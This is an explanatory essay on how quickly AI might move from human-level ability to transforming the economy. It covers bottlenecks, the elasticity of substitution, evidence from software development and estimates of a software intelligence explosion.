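# How fast AI could go from human-level ability to transforming the physical world

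## What lies between human-level AI and a transformed world?

Human-level AI is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. Cognitive work is roughly anything a person could do through a computer, such as writing software, designing a bridge, planning an experiment or keeping a company's accounts. It excludes physical work such as laying bricks and drawing blood. Transformative AI is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, introduced the term in 2016 for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Later authors often quantify this as economic growth about ten times as fast as before.

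Human-level AI could exist for some time without transforming the physical world. Even millions of AI engineers would still need someone to pour the concrete, connect the power and sign the permit. Complementary factors are the inputs other than intelligence that a task needs, such as machines, energy, experimental data, time or permission. The bottleneck is the one that limits output at a given moment. How long the transformation takes depends on which bottlenecks come up and how quickly abundant intelligence can get past them.

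Authors measure the time from human-level AI to a transformed world from different starting points. The most common term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), has no settled meaning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, collects definitions that range from systems able to do most economically valuable work to systems that match the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor". The review cites this 69-year gap as an example of how strongly a question's framing affects the answers.

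### Two speeds

Capability takeoff is how quickly AI abilities improve around and after human level. Impact takeoff is how quickly AI's effects on the world grow over the same period. Either can be faster than the other.

Even in pure mathematics, which needs no factories or clinical trials, AI's capability can run ahead of its consequences because people still have to read the results. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician affiliated with the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed it over about six weeks with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), the proof consisted of some 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each logical step mechanically, and came without a paper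 that a person could read. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later. Peer review lags far behind, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still lists the problem as open.

The wait has been much longer in physical industry. Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power.

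AI's impact can also grow faster than its capabilities. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but the model behind it did not improve nearly as fast. A delayed release could produce a larger jump. If a company reserved its best systems for its own research for three years and then sold access to everyone, use would multiply within months, even though the systems had hardly changed since the week before the release.

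### Amodei's framework

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives one general account of this transition in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He measures time from the arrival of what he calls "powerful AI", and avoids the term AGI because he finds it imprecise and loaded with science-fiction baggage.

Under his demanding definition, the system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, and can prove unsolved theorems or write a difficult codebase from scratch. It can use whatever a person working remotely uses, including video, a keyboard and the internet. It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and asks for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, though it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, which work separately or together, and each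 reads and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. AI systems in 2024 already worked about that fast, reading a page in a couple of seconds and writing one in about twenty. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei's threshold is well above human-level AI. A forecaster who measures from that threshold will therefore report a shorter transition than one who measures from the point when AI matches an ordinary professional, even if both expect exactly the same course of events.

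Amodei rejects two extreme views of what happens next. One is that superior intelligence would build on itself and transform the world within seconds or days. He objects that building hardware and running biological experiments take time, whoever plans them. He thinks AI probably will design better AI, but he expects the effect to be smaller than people imagine, because a smarter system would still be limited by the same factors other than intelligence.

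The opposite view is that data and social factors already determine the pace of progress, so better-than-human intelligence would add very little. Amodei does not think this view is crazy, and he credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias with raising it as a serious concern, though he doubts that either fully holds it. He replies that he can think of hundreds of scientific and even social problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much faster, provided they could act in the world and not only analyse it. This reply rests on his judgement, and a sceptic could fairly ask for measurements.

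To get beyond the two extremes, Amodei borrows the economic idea of marginal returns, the extra output that one more unit of an input brings. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring another pilot. He proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much additional intelligence would help with a given task, and how soon. Economists have formal models of this, which depend on how easily one input can replace another. Amodei then lists five factors that he thinks will limit or complement intelligence once it is abundant.

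### Five limits

Cells and animals develop at a fixed pace, hardware takes time to test, and people take time to answer. Amodei groups these delays under the speed of the outside world. They add up when each step depends on the last. A project of ten experiments in sequence, each with three months in the laboratory and three months of analysis and planning, lasts five years. If the analysis and planning took no time, it would still last two and a half years. A three-week cell culture would still take three weeks, even though an AI at 100 times human speed could do nearly six years' worth of human thinking in that time.

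A lack of data can stop progress even when there is plenty of intelligence. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories, but accelerators produce too little data to choose between them. Amodei is not sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Intrinsic complexity means that some systems resist prediction however good the predictor is. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity, small errors grow exponentially. If the error doubles every day, each thousandfold improvement in measurement precision extends the useful forecast by only ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

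Human constraints include legal requirements for clinical trials, people's willingness to change their habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei cites nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators as technologies that worked but had less effect because of regulation or misplaced fear, though how misplaced the fear was in each case is disputable. These constraints slow AI down only if it respects them. Amodei assumes an AI that does not want to break laws or harm people, and he treats the alternative as a separate discussion about risk.

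Physical laws are the last constraint on the list. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before they become unreliable. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which limits how densely anyone can pack computation. Today's computers use far more energy than that, so this limit will not constrain them soon.

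Amodei offers the list as a guess, and its entries overlap. He calls physical laws a starker version of the first factor, and he says that in biology the shortage of good data, the slowness of experiments and the complexity of organisms are linked.

### The short run and the long run

Four of the five limits can loosen with time. A biologist who needs results from live animals has to wait for the animals in the short run, but somebody may eventually invent a method that yields the same knowledge from cells in a dish. Physicists may get the accelerator they need. Reformers may improve the system of clinical trials or set up new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy, or the science may become good enough to make trials on people cheaper and less necessary. Each of these changes would route around a bottleneck by removing, replacing or enlarging the limiting factor.

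In Amodei's picture, other factors heavily constrain intelligence at first and less so as the years pass, though they never disappear completely. The remaining question, he writes, is "how fast it all happens and in what order".

The framework contains no rates, so someone who accepts every item on the list could expect the transition to take five years or fifty, depending on how long each detour takes. Amodei is at the fast end. He thinks most diseases could be defeated within five to ten years of powerful AI if everything goes right. He runs a company that sells AI, and he concedes in the essay that such companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about its benefits.

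### Forecasting in stages

A staged forecast is one way to put numbers on Amodei's question. The forecaster divides the transition from human-level AI to a transformed world into successive stages, then asks when each one starts, how fast it runs and what limits it. The term is descriptive and doesn't refer to an established school of forecasting.

Sarma and colleagues divide the path from human-level AI to a transformed world into three stages. First a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Then firms and individuals build it into products and routines. Finally it affects productivity, labour markets or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are forecasting different stages. Sarma and colleagues add that past gaps between stages may be a poor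 guide to future ones, since software spreads almost instantly and sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. One can also divide the path by sector, since AI research, laboratory science and heavy industry each move on their own schedule and face different shortages.

Such forecasts sometimes express speed as a growth rate and sometimes as a doubling time. A quantity that grows at a continuous rate *g* per year is *e^(gt)* times its original size after *t* years. It has doubled when *e^(gt)* = 2, so the doubling time in years is ln 2 / *g*, or about 0.69 divided by *g*.

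| Continuous growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.35 times |
| 10% | 6.9 years | 2.7 times |
| 30% | 2.3 years | 20 times |
| 69% | 1 year | about 1,000 times |

The world economy grows at about 3% a year, so the tenfold acceleration in the usual definition of transformative AI would take it from the first row to the third. (If 30% is the increase from one year to the next, and not a continuous rate, the doubling time is 2.6 years. The distinction hardly matters at 3%, but at high rates it does.)

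When a quantity doubles within months, its growth is easier to picture as a yearly factor, 2 raised to the power 12/*d*, where *d* is the doubling time in months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the model can complete with a given reliability. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares METR's original doubling time of seven months with a later estimate of three and a half. Time horizons grow 3.3 times a year at the first rate and about tenfold at the second. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, so a difference of a few months in the doubling time leads to very different projections after two or three years.

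An invented example shows why the stages matter. Suppose a fleet of robots has to grow a thousandfold, which takes ten doublings. At first people assemble the robots, skilled workers are scarce, and the fleet doubles every year. After four doublings the robots take over the assembly, factory construction becomes the limit, and the fleet doubles every six months. The first four doublings take four years and the other six take three, for a total of seven years. Projecting the early rate over the whole expansion would give ten years, and using the later rate from the start would give five. A stage-by-stage estimate can still be too short if it leaves out a limit, or too long if it treats every known limit as permanent.

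### How near the starting line is

By late November 2026, AI systems had come much closer to human level in some kinds of work than in others. METR's newest measurements show that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, a length that doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Their judgement is weaker. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI agents working alone at the company completed an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez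 Naam finds that at 80% reliability, the length of real tasks AI can complete is only about 16 minutes of human work for OpenAI and nine for Google, while estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. Some prominent people nevertheless say that AI has already reached human level. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI in September that "I do think we're there", but gave no definition or test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. After the Riemann proof, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that there were still no fully self-driving cars and no robots that come close to an eight-year-old (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). LeCun's examples bear more on physical skill than on cognitive work.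 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). If human level means doing essentially all cognitive work, the evidence favours the view that AI has not reached it, since agents that fail at about half of short research tasks cannot replace the researchers who set them.

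## How much does extra intelligence help when other inputs stay scarce?

Amodei's question about the marginal returns to intelligence has an exact answer for a project whose steps follow one another. Suppose AI speeds up some steps and leaves the rest alone. If the accelerated steps used to take a share *s* of the project's time and now run *k* times as fast, the project needs (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* of its former time. The speed-up is the inverse:

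speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for a laboratory. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person finishes the thinking in 0.9 days. The laboratory still takes 10 days, so the project takes 10.9 days, about nine times as fast. An AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast would save less than one more day. If thinking makes up a share *s* of the original time, the speed-up stays below 1/(1 − *s*), which here is 10, however fast the AI thinks. Halving the laboratory's delay would help more. With the AI that thinks 100 times as fast, it would cut the total to 5.9 days and raise the speed-up to about 17.

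Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate the gain from speeding up one part of a machine. The law assumes that people keep doing the project the same way. A team with unlimited thinking available might simulate more and order fewer experiments, or plan experiments that can run at the same time. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to describe how far one input can replace another in this way.

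### How easily one input replaces another

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs only work in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. At infinity, either input can do the whole job. The scarce input caps output, no matter how much there is of the other, only when the elasticity is below 1.

The standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function, looks like this for two equally weighted inputs:

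*Y* = (½ *I^r* + ½ *X^r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *Y* is output, *I* is intelligence, *X* is everything else (such as laboratory time) and σ is the elasticity. Both inputs start at 1, so output does too, and then *I* grows while *X* stays fixed. If σ is below 1, *r* is negative, so *I^r* shrinks towards zero and output approaches (½)^(1/*r*), which equals 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is 1, so unlimited intelligence only doubles output. At 0.8, the exponent is 4, so output rises at most 16-fold.

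| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the intelligence | Output with unlimited intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 1.35 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 5.3 times | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 7.5 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 10 times | no limit |

A high ceiling also takes a very large increase in intelligence to approach. At an elasticity of 0.8, even a millionfold increase in intelligence raises output only 14-fold. The elasticity therefore matters much more for forecasts about nearly unlimited intelligence than for forecasts about a hundredfold increase.

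If the improved input starts with a weight *s* instead of one half, output rises by a factor of ((1 − *s*) + *s k^r*)^(1/*r*). At an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1 and this formula becomes Amdahl's law.

Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution between machine intelligence and the inputs it is likely to run short of. The closest available estimates are for capital and labour. Charles Jones and Tonetti's preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), cites a review of many studies with a preferred estimate of 0.3, and individual papers with estimates from 0.4 to 0.7. These values would put the ceiling in the two-input example between 1.35 and 5. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for substitution between tasks because the published estimates also capture firms shifting tasks from workers to machines, which makes capital and labour look easier to swap than the tasks themselves are.

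A chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti point out that the share of American business income that goes to information technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. We would expect this if the elasticity is below 1, because the price of an increasingly abundant input then falls faster than its use grows. I expect raw intelligence to follow the same pattern wherever people still have to do the rest of the job. But human-level AI could take over much of that remaining work, which past computers could not do.

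### How much faster could research go?

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models the marginal returns to intelligence in a laboratory with a fixed budget. Research in the model consists of many tasks, and how much AI accelerates it depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how productive machines are at those tasks, and how strongly the slowest tasks limit overall progress. His central value for the strength of these bottlenecks corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5.

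About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If machines became infinitely productive at everything they already do, and people still did the rest, research would go 2.25 times as fast. The simple ceiling 1/(1 − *s*), where *s* is that one-third share, gives only 1.5 because it leaves out the money saved. Once the machine tasks cost nothing, the laboratory can spend the freed third of its budget on the tasks that people do. That buys 1.5 times as much of the scarce input, which raises the speedup to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. A single laboratory can do this by hiring more people, but all laboratories together cannot if the trained people do not exist.

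Much of that third pays for buildings, microscopes and materials, which smarter AI does not replace. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, infinite intelligence would speed up research by just 44%.

The gains become much larger when AI also takes over tasks from people. If machines were infinitely productive, taking over a quarter of the human tasks would make research four times as fast, and taking over nine-tenths would make it 225 times as fast. To reach the tenfold acceleration that Benjamin Jones counts as transformative, AI has to take over about half of the human tasks, however productive it is. If it takes over 60%, machines must also become about 100 times as productive as they are now. If it takes over 80%, they need to become only ten times as productive. The range of tasks that AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does them.

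Human-level AI would be able to do nearly all the tasks in pure mathematics or software design. In drug development and particle physics, experiments are a large part of the work, so the same AI might speed up those fields only modestly.

The evidence for an elasticity near 0.5 comes mainly from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, who estimated how team output depends on individual members in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found bottlenecks in every field, and the median elasticity was close to 0.5. But the study compared people with other people, so its results may not apply to machines. Jones also suggests an informal test: whether a field took off when one of its important tasks became vastly easier. Inverting a large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, but economics has not sped up nearly as much.

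### Weak links in the whole economy

A discovery changes little until the rest of the economy puts it to use, and slow sectors can hold back fast ones there too. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back output weak links. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that now earn a share *s* of national income, and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and is less than 1.

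Software accounts for about 2% of American output, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2% at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work at a third of output. Making that work infinitely productive would raise output by 18% at an elasticity of 0.3 and 50% at 0.5, and would more than triple it at 0.75. These estimates assume the rest of the economy stays fixed, so the office workers whom AI replaces do not move to other jobs and nobody uses the new intelligence to invent better machines.

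Jones and Tonetti's second model lets the economy adjust, with automation producing ideas and ideas producing more automation. They base it on the history of American business, using ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge when machines took them over, a method they call heroic. By this count, machines did about a third of the tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened, so past growth came mostly from extending machines to more weak links. The result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation. If the true pace was half that, machines' measured lead over people in yearly improvement falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

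The model's forecasts depend on how fast machines improve. If machines improve as fast as they have in American business as a whole, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above the old trend. If they improve everywhere as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. An infinite income means the equations omit some physical limit, but the acceleration before that point is still informative.

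Neither version specifies when human-level AI arrives. Both extend past rates of automation, so we can learn little from them about an economy in which machines can suddenly do nearly all cognitive work. A blog post, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), puts growth at 30% or more by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of another version of the paper, mainly because the post's author expects automation to come sooner. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the wider disagreement between economists and AI developers to their views on weak links.

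In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) concludes that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. He adds that harm could come sooner because damage to a single link can have severe effects. An AI that excels only at software could still help someone attack the financial system.

### Which work is really a bottleneck?

Jones and Tonetti treat every task as essential, but Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, growing food, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at its present level without holding anything else back or becoming ever more expensive. Restrepo suggests hospitality, the arts and perhaps academic economics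 as examples.

Restrepo argues that AI will eventually do all the bottleneck work. If people alone perform one such task while machines expand everything else, each additional hour of that task becomes more valuable. Eventually it is worth more than the computing power needed to automate it, as long as that amount is finite. Once machines can do every bottleneck task, output grows as fast as computing power, which he defines to include the energy needed for physical work. If AI also does the science, growth is faster still, at 1 + 1/β times the growth rate of computing power, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With β at 2 and computing power growing 20% a year, the economy would grow 30% a year.

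The conclusion depends heavily on the premises that AI can do any work, including physical and social work, at some finite cost, and that computing power grows without bound. Restrepo gives no dates for the transition but describes two forms it could take. If computing power is the scarce input, automation spreads gradually, starting for each skill with the tasks that need the least computing power. If algorithms are the obstacle, each breakthrough takes effect at once, so change comes in jumps.

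### What routing around a bottleneck does to the numbers

One way around a bottleneck is to shrink the share of work that AI cannot accelerate. If that share is *u*, the speed-up can be at most 1/*u*. If *u* starts at *u*₀ and halves every two years, the maximum speed-up doubles every two years, reaching (1/*u*₀) × 2^(*t*/2) after *t* years. In the table, half of the work is unautomated at the start, and AI does the automated work 100 times as fast as people.

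| Year | Unautomated share | Ceiling | Actual speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 25% | 4 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 8 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 6.3% | 16 | 14 |
| 8 | 3.1% | 32 | 24 |
| 10 | 1.6% | 64 | 39 |

The table assumes that the unautomated share of tasks halves every two years, which would be very fast by historical standards. In Jones and Tonetti's data, that share shrank by about 1.7% a year in American business, a rate that halves it in 41 years. In the computer industry it shrank by 4.2% a year, which halves it in more than 16 years. Those rates reflect what a limited number of human engineers could automate, so they do not rule out a much faster pace once engineering effort is abundant.

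Each halving of the unautomated share doubles the ceiling if the elasticity is 0.5, but raises it by only about 35% if the elasticity is 0.3.

A new method can also make inputs easier to substitute for one another. Farmers once tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor that steers by satellite. Tilling is still essential, but it no longer depends on human muscle. In the two-input example, raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.8 lifts the ceiling from 2 to 16, and raising it to 1 removes the ceiling. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) defines transformative AI as AI that lets capital replace labour well enough to drive growth on its own.

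Finally, the scarce input itself can grow. With unlimited intelligence and an elasticity σ below 1, output in the two-input example is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times *X*. The elasticity therefore determines the size of the initial jump, and after that output grows at the same rate as *X*. If laboratory capacity doubles every three years, for example, so does output.

### What has happened in software

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because developers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, between 2022 and 2026. They combined public records with Microsoft's data on AI tool use, and matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, so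 that the comparison group would contain few unrecorded AI users.

Autocomplete tools, which suggest code as a developer types, raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The effect was smaller at each stage of development after commits.

| Stage of work | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool |
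|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A seventeenfold increase in code led to a 30% increase in released software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work still needed to review, combine and launch the code. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. In their model, a modest tool used near the end of the process can raise final output more than a powerful one used at the start, because its gains pass through fewer human stages.

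They also looked at four large app marketplaces. The total number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Developers chose when to adopt AI, and some may have done so at the start of a busy period. To guard against this, Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their previous 12 weeks of activity and ran the same test on tools without AI. Their figures for autocomplete are somewhat above the 26% found in earlier field experiments. Results for newer tools vary more. In a 2025 randomised trial by Becker and colleagues, experienced developers were 19% slower with AI agents. Demirer and colleagues also leave out software that companies write for their own use, and they count releases without measuring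 whether each one became better. Still, the steady decline in gains from code to releases is hard to explain without some bottleneck at the later stages.

The elasticity of 0.25 reflects the tools and working habits of those years. Human review limits output because AI code still needs checking. A more reliable AI could also do much of the checking, and the share of work left to humans would shrink.

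### Can anyone be sure that a bottleneck will last?

Forecasts of slow change often rest on the claim that some obstacle has no way around it. That claim is hard to defend because it requires foreseeing every method that millions of capable AI researchers might try. Scarcity also increases the reward for finding a workaround. Trammell and Korinek show that even if robots never become cheaper, rising wages eventually make it profitable to build them, provided that robots can do the work at all.

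An economy can transform its industry while some human services barely change, so some of the obstacles that economists propose may not slow that transformation much. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for decades, such as running a kindergarten, calming a patient with dementia at night, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. A shortage of electricians could delay a factory, but a shortage of kindergarten teachers would hardly do so once machines ran the factory. The teacher shortage could still hold down measured economic growth if people spent more and more of their income on teaching.

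Even if each bottleneck is likely to be solved, solving all of them may be unlikely. If a project faces ten independent bottlenecks and each has a 90% chance of being solved within five years, the chance that all ten will be solved by then is only 35%. But solving most of them still helps a great deal. If AI can speed up everything in a project except ten equal delays that together take a tenth of its time, removing nine of those delays raises the maximum speed-up from 10 times to 100 times.

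New methods can also create new work for people. Benjamin Jones cites a discussion in which Bronwyn Hall observes that computers took over key tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the important ones. This precedent applies less to human-level AI, which could also do the new cognitive tasks, but new physical tasks could still accumulate.

How soon machines take over tasks may matter more than whether they eventually take over all of them. In the slower version of Jones and Tonetti's model, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or people keep 3% of tasks forever. In the faster version, growth departs from that path within a decade because machines improve and take over the other tasks much sooner.

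## How far could AI improve itself before chips and electricity run short?

Human-level AI would probably speed up AI research before any other field, because almost all the work happens on computers and the companies that build the AI also employ the researchers. Progress in AI comes partly from compute, the processing power of chips, and partly from software, which here includes training methods, data, model designs and the tools around a finished model. Adding compute means building factories and power plants. Better software can run on chips a company already has, so software could improve much faster than compute could grow, at least for a while.

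In the software feedback loop, AI improves AI algorithms on a fixed stock of chips, and the resulting better AI does the next round of research. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find and how much the research needs more chips.

### How the loop works

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, lays out the argument in detail. Training a frontier model takes so much compute that the same chips can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Forethought expects many millions within a few years. Once AI can do all the work of AI research, a company could put a large share of these copies to work on improving AI. They would find ways to reduce the compute each copy needs, so the same chips could run more copies, which would look for further improvements.

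The first such workforce might be much less productive than the same number of human experts. If an early system needs thousands of seconds of computation to do as much useful thinking as an expert does in one second, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Efficiency gains would then reduce the computation needed.

Forethought illustrates the loop with an AI that writes research papers. At first, one copy writes one paper a month, and doubling efficiency takes two papers. After two months, the chips can run two copies. If the next doubling requires six papers, the two copies need three months. If the one after that requires 18, four copies need four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing. But suppose each doubling requires only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. Then the second doubling takes a month and a half, the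 third takes just over a month, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Physical limits would end the process long before that, but a great deal of progress could happen first. Forethought calls this case a software intelligence explosion.

One number separates the two cases. The return to software research, *r*, is how many times software doubles when the total amount of research to date doubles. On fixed chips, a doubling of software also doubles the automated workforce. The next doubling requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one, and twice as many researchers share the work, so it takes

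2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long. This is less than 1 only if *r* is greater than 1. For progress to accelerate, each doubling of research effort must yield more than one doubling of software quality.

The table shows how long ten doublings would take, which is roughly a thousandfold improvement. It borrows Forethought's assumption that the first doubling after full automation takes one month. (Forethought put the doubling time at about six months in 2025, with human researchers.)

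| Return *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 14 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 5 months |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 3 months |

Whether *r* exceeds 1 makes little practical difference over ten doublings, although most of the debate is about that threshold. An *r* of 0.9 brings a thousandfold improvement only four months later than an *r* of 1. The difference between 0.7 and 0.5 matters far more. The value of *r* also has to fall to zero as software approaches the best that a given set of chips can do, and nobody knows how far above human level that limit is.

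### Estimating the return

Researchers can estimate *r* today by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Forethought gives most weight to the estimate for image recognition. The research group Epoch AI compared the fall in the compute needed to train an image recognition system with the rise in the number of researchers, and estimated a median *r* of 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4). Epoch's central estimates for related fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that AI needs to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems.

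Forethought then adjusts these figures by judgement. Epoch's estimate for images covers only training efficiency, so it leaves out entirely new abilities and improvements made after training, such as better prompting. Forethought thinks each of these could up to double the return, and settles on a best guess of 1 to 4. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips, while the loop would have to run on a fixed supply.

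These adjustments are larger than the distance between the original estimate and the threshold, so the data alone cannot show whether the return is above or below 1. The measurements are also rough. A count of researchers reveals little about their quality, and reducing the compute needed to train a model does not automatically reduce the compute needed to run it, which is the reduction that enlarges the automated workforce. Later estimates have not narrowed the range much. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists central values from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

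### Experiments need chips too

AI companies use most of their research compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs for its products. Millions of automated researchers on the same chips would have far more ideas than they could test.

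Forethought suggests several ways around this shortage. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. Researchers can test an idea on a small model and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models with less than a thousandth of its training compute. Abundant AI labour could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, choose more informative experiments and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. Finally, researchers could shift towards methods that need little compute, such as better prompts and tools for existing models.

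Small experiments are much less useful if the best ideas work only on large models. Tadepalli cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without individual innovations and extrapolated the results to large scale. Of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, a factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, and a factor of only 2.6 came from changes that help equally at any scale. If this is right, much of what looks like software progress depended on growing compute.

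Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this idea, in which a model's capability equals its training compute multiplied by either the quality of its algorithms or its compute, whichever is smaller. Once the quality of the algorithms matches the compute, improving them further adds nothing without more chips. But they also offer a less discouraging explanation. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have looked for other kinds of algorithms and might have found them.

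### Can researchers replace compute?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. They estimated it from how much more compute per researcher companies use when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. A larger shift means that one can replace the other more easily. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 yearly observations in all.

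The paper's two estimates of how easily researchers can substitute for compute contradict each other. The elasticity of substitution is 2.58 if progress depends on the raw amount of compute, which makes the two good substitutes. If progress instead depends on the number of experiments close to the size of the latest models, the estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the paper's model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

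Both answers come from the same trend of companies devoting a growing share of their spending to compute. The price of compute fell sharply relative to wages, so this is what we would expect if compute were a good substitute for labour. But the latest models grew so quickly that the price of one full-size experiment rose faster than wages. If that is the relevant price, companies spent a growing share on something that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

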